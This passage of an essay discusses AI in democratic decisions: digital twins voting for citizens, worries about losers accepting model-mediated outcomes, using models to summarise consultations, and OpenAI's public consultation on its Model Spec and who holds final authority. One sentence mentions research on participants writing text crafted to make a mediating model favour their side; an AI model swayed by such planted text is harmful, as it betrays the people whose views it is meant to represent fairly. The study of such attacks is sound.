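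An advocate of digital twins could answer that most people already leave nearly all legislation to politicians, so a twin that voted on an obscure fisheries regulation would not replace a debate its owner was going to join. This is a fair reply for decisions she would otherwise have taken no part in, but the convenience of a twin would also tempt people to use it for decisions they would have thought about. The objection about static preferences also remains, because a twin can't show what its owner would have concluded from an argument she never heard.

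Lazar and Manuali are also concerned about how a system would treat the losers. People accept defeat in an election partly because they can see how the count produced it. In the study *Generative Social Choice*, a language model wrote statements to represent participants' views on abortion policy, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali point out that the other 16% were less satisfied, and they expect people to be more critical when a real law is at stake. The incentive to cheat would also grow. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which participants write text designed to make a mediating model favour their side.

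Like Revel and Pénigaud, Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but see a role for them in public discussion. Models could translate for people who don't speak the national language, help citizens find information, or summarise responses to a public consultation. The summaries would still need checking, because models tend to report common views well and miss unusual ones. If a consultation on a wind farm received thousands of comments about jobs and three about visas, a summary might leave out the three about visas.

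### OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec

Companies have begun to consult the public about how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI reported comparing people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document describing how it wants its models to behave. It introduced the results by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

The participants were the roughly 1,000 people who contributed to the CoVal dataset. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They ranked answers but did not review the Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by applying the Spec.

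When OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to apply the Spec, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about people's tastes rather than from the Spec, so the 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems.

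OpenAI then turned disagreements into proposed changes. In one method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted proposals. In another, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The methods could interpret the responses differently. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

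OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and dangers that individual rankings couldn't reveal, such as the risk that people would use permissive rules for mass political persuasion. They were less likely to adopt proposals that affected higher-ranking rules in the Spec. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

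The exercise supports a modest claim to represent people much better than an ambitious one. OpenAI can fairly say that it consulted a varied group of people and changed some of its rules in response. It has also said that such exercises help to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, which suggests far more power than the participants had, since they couldn't choose the questions, veto a change or replace the reviewers. The division of authority was plain when the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models.

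OpenAI had good reasons not to treat the rankings as binding, and Revel and Pénigaud also want such exercises to be advisory. But they assume that institutions accountable to the public will still make the binding decisions. When a company consults people about its own product and treats their input as advisory, the decision stays with managers whom neither participants nor users elected.

To make its interpretation easier to challenge, OpenAI could show participants the proposals it drew from their answers, including those it turned down, and publish their verdicts. It has already released the dataset, so critics can use the rankings and written reasons to argue that participants wanted a different Spec, although OpenAI would still decide whether to adopt it.
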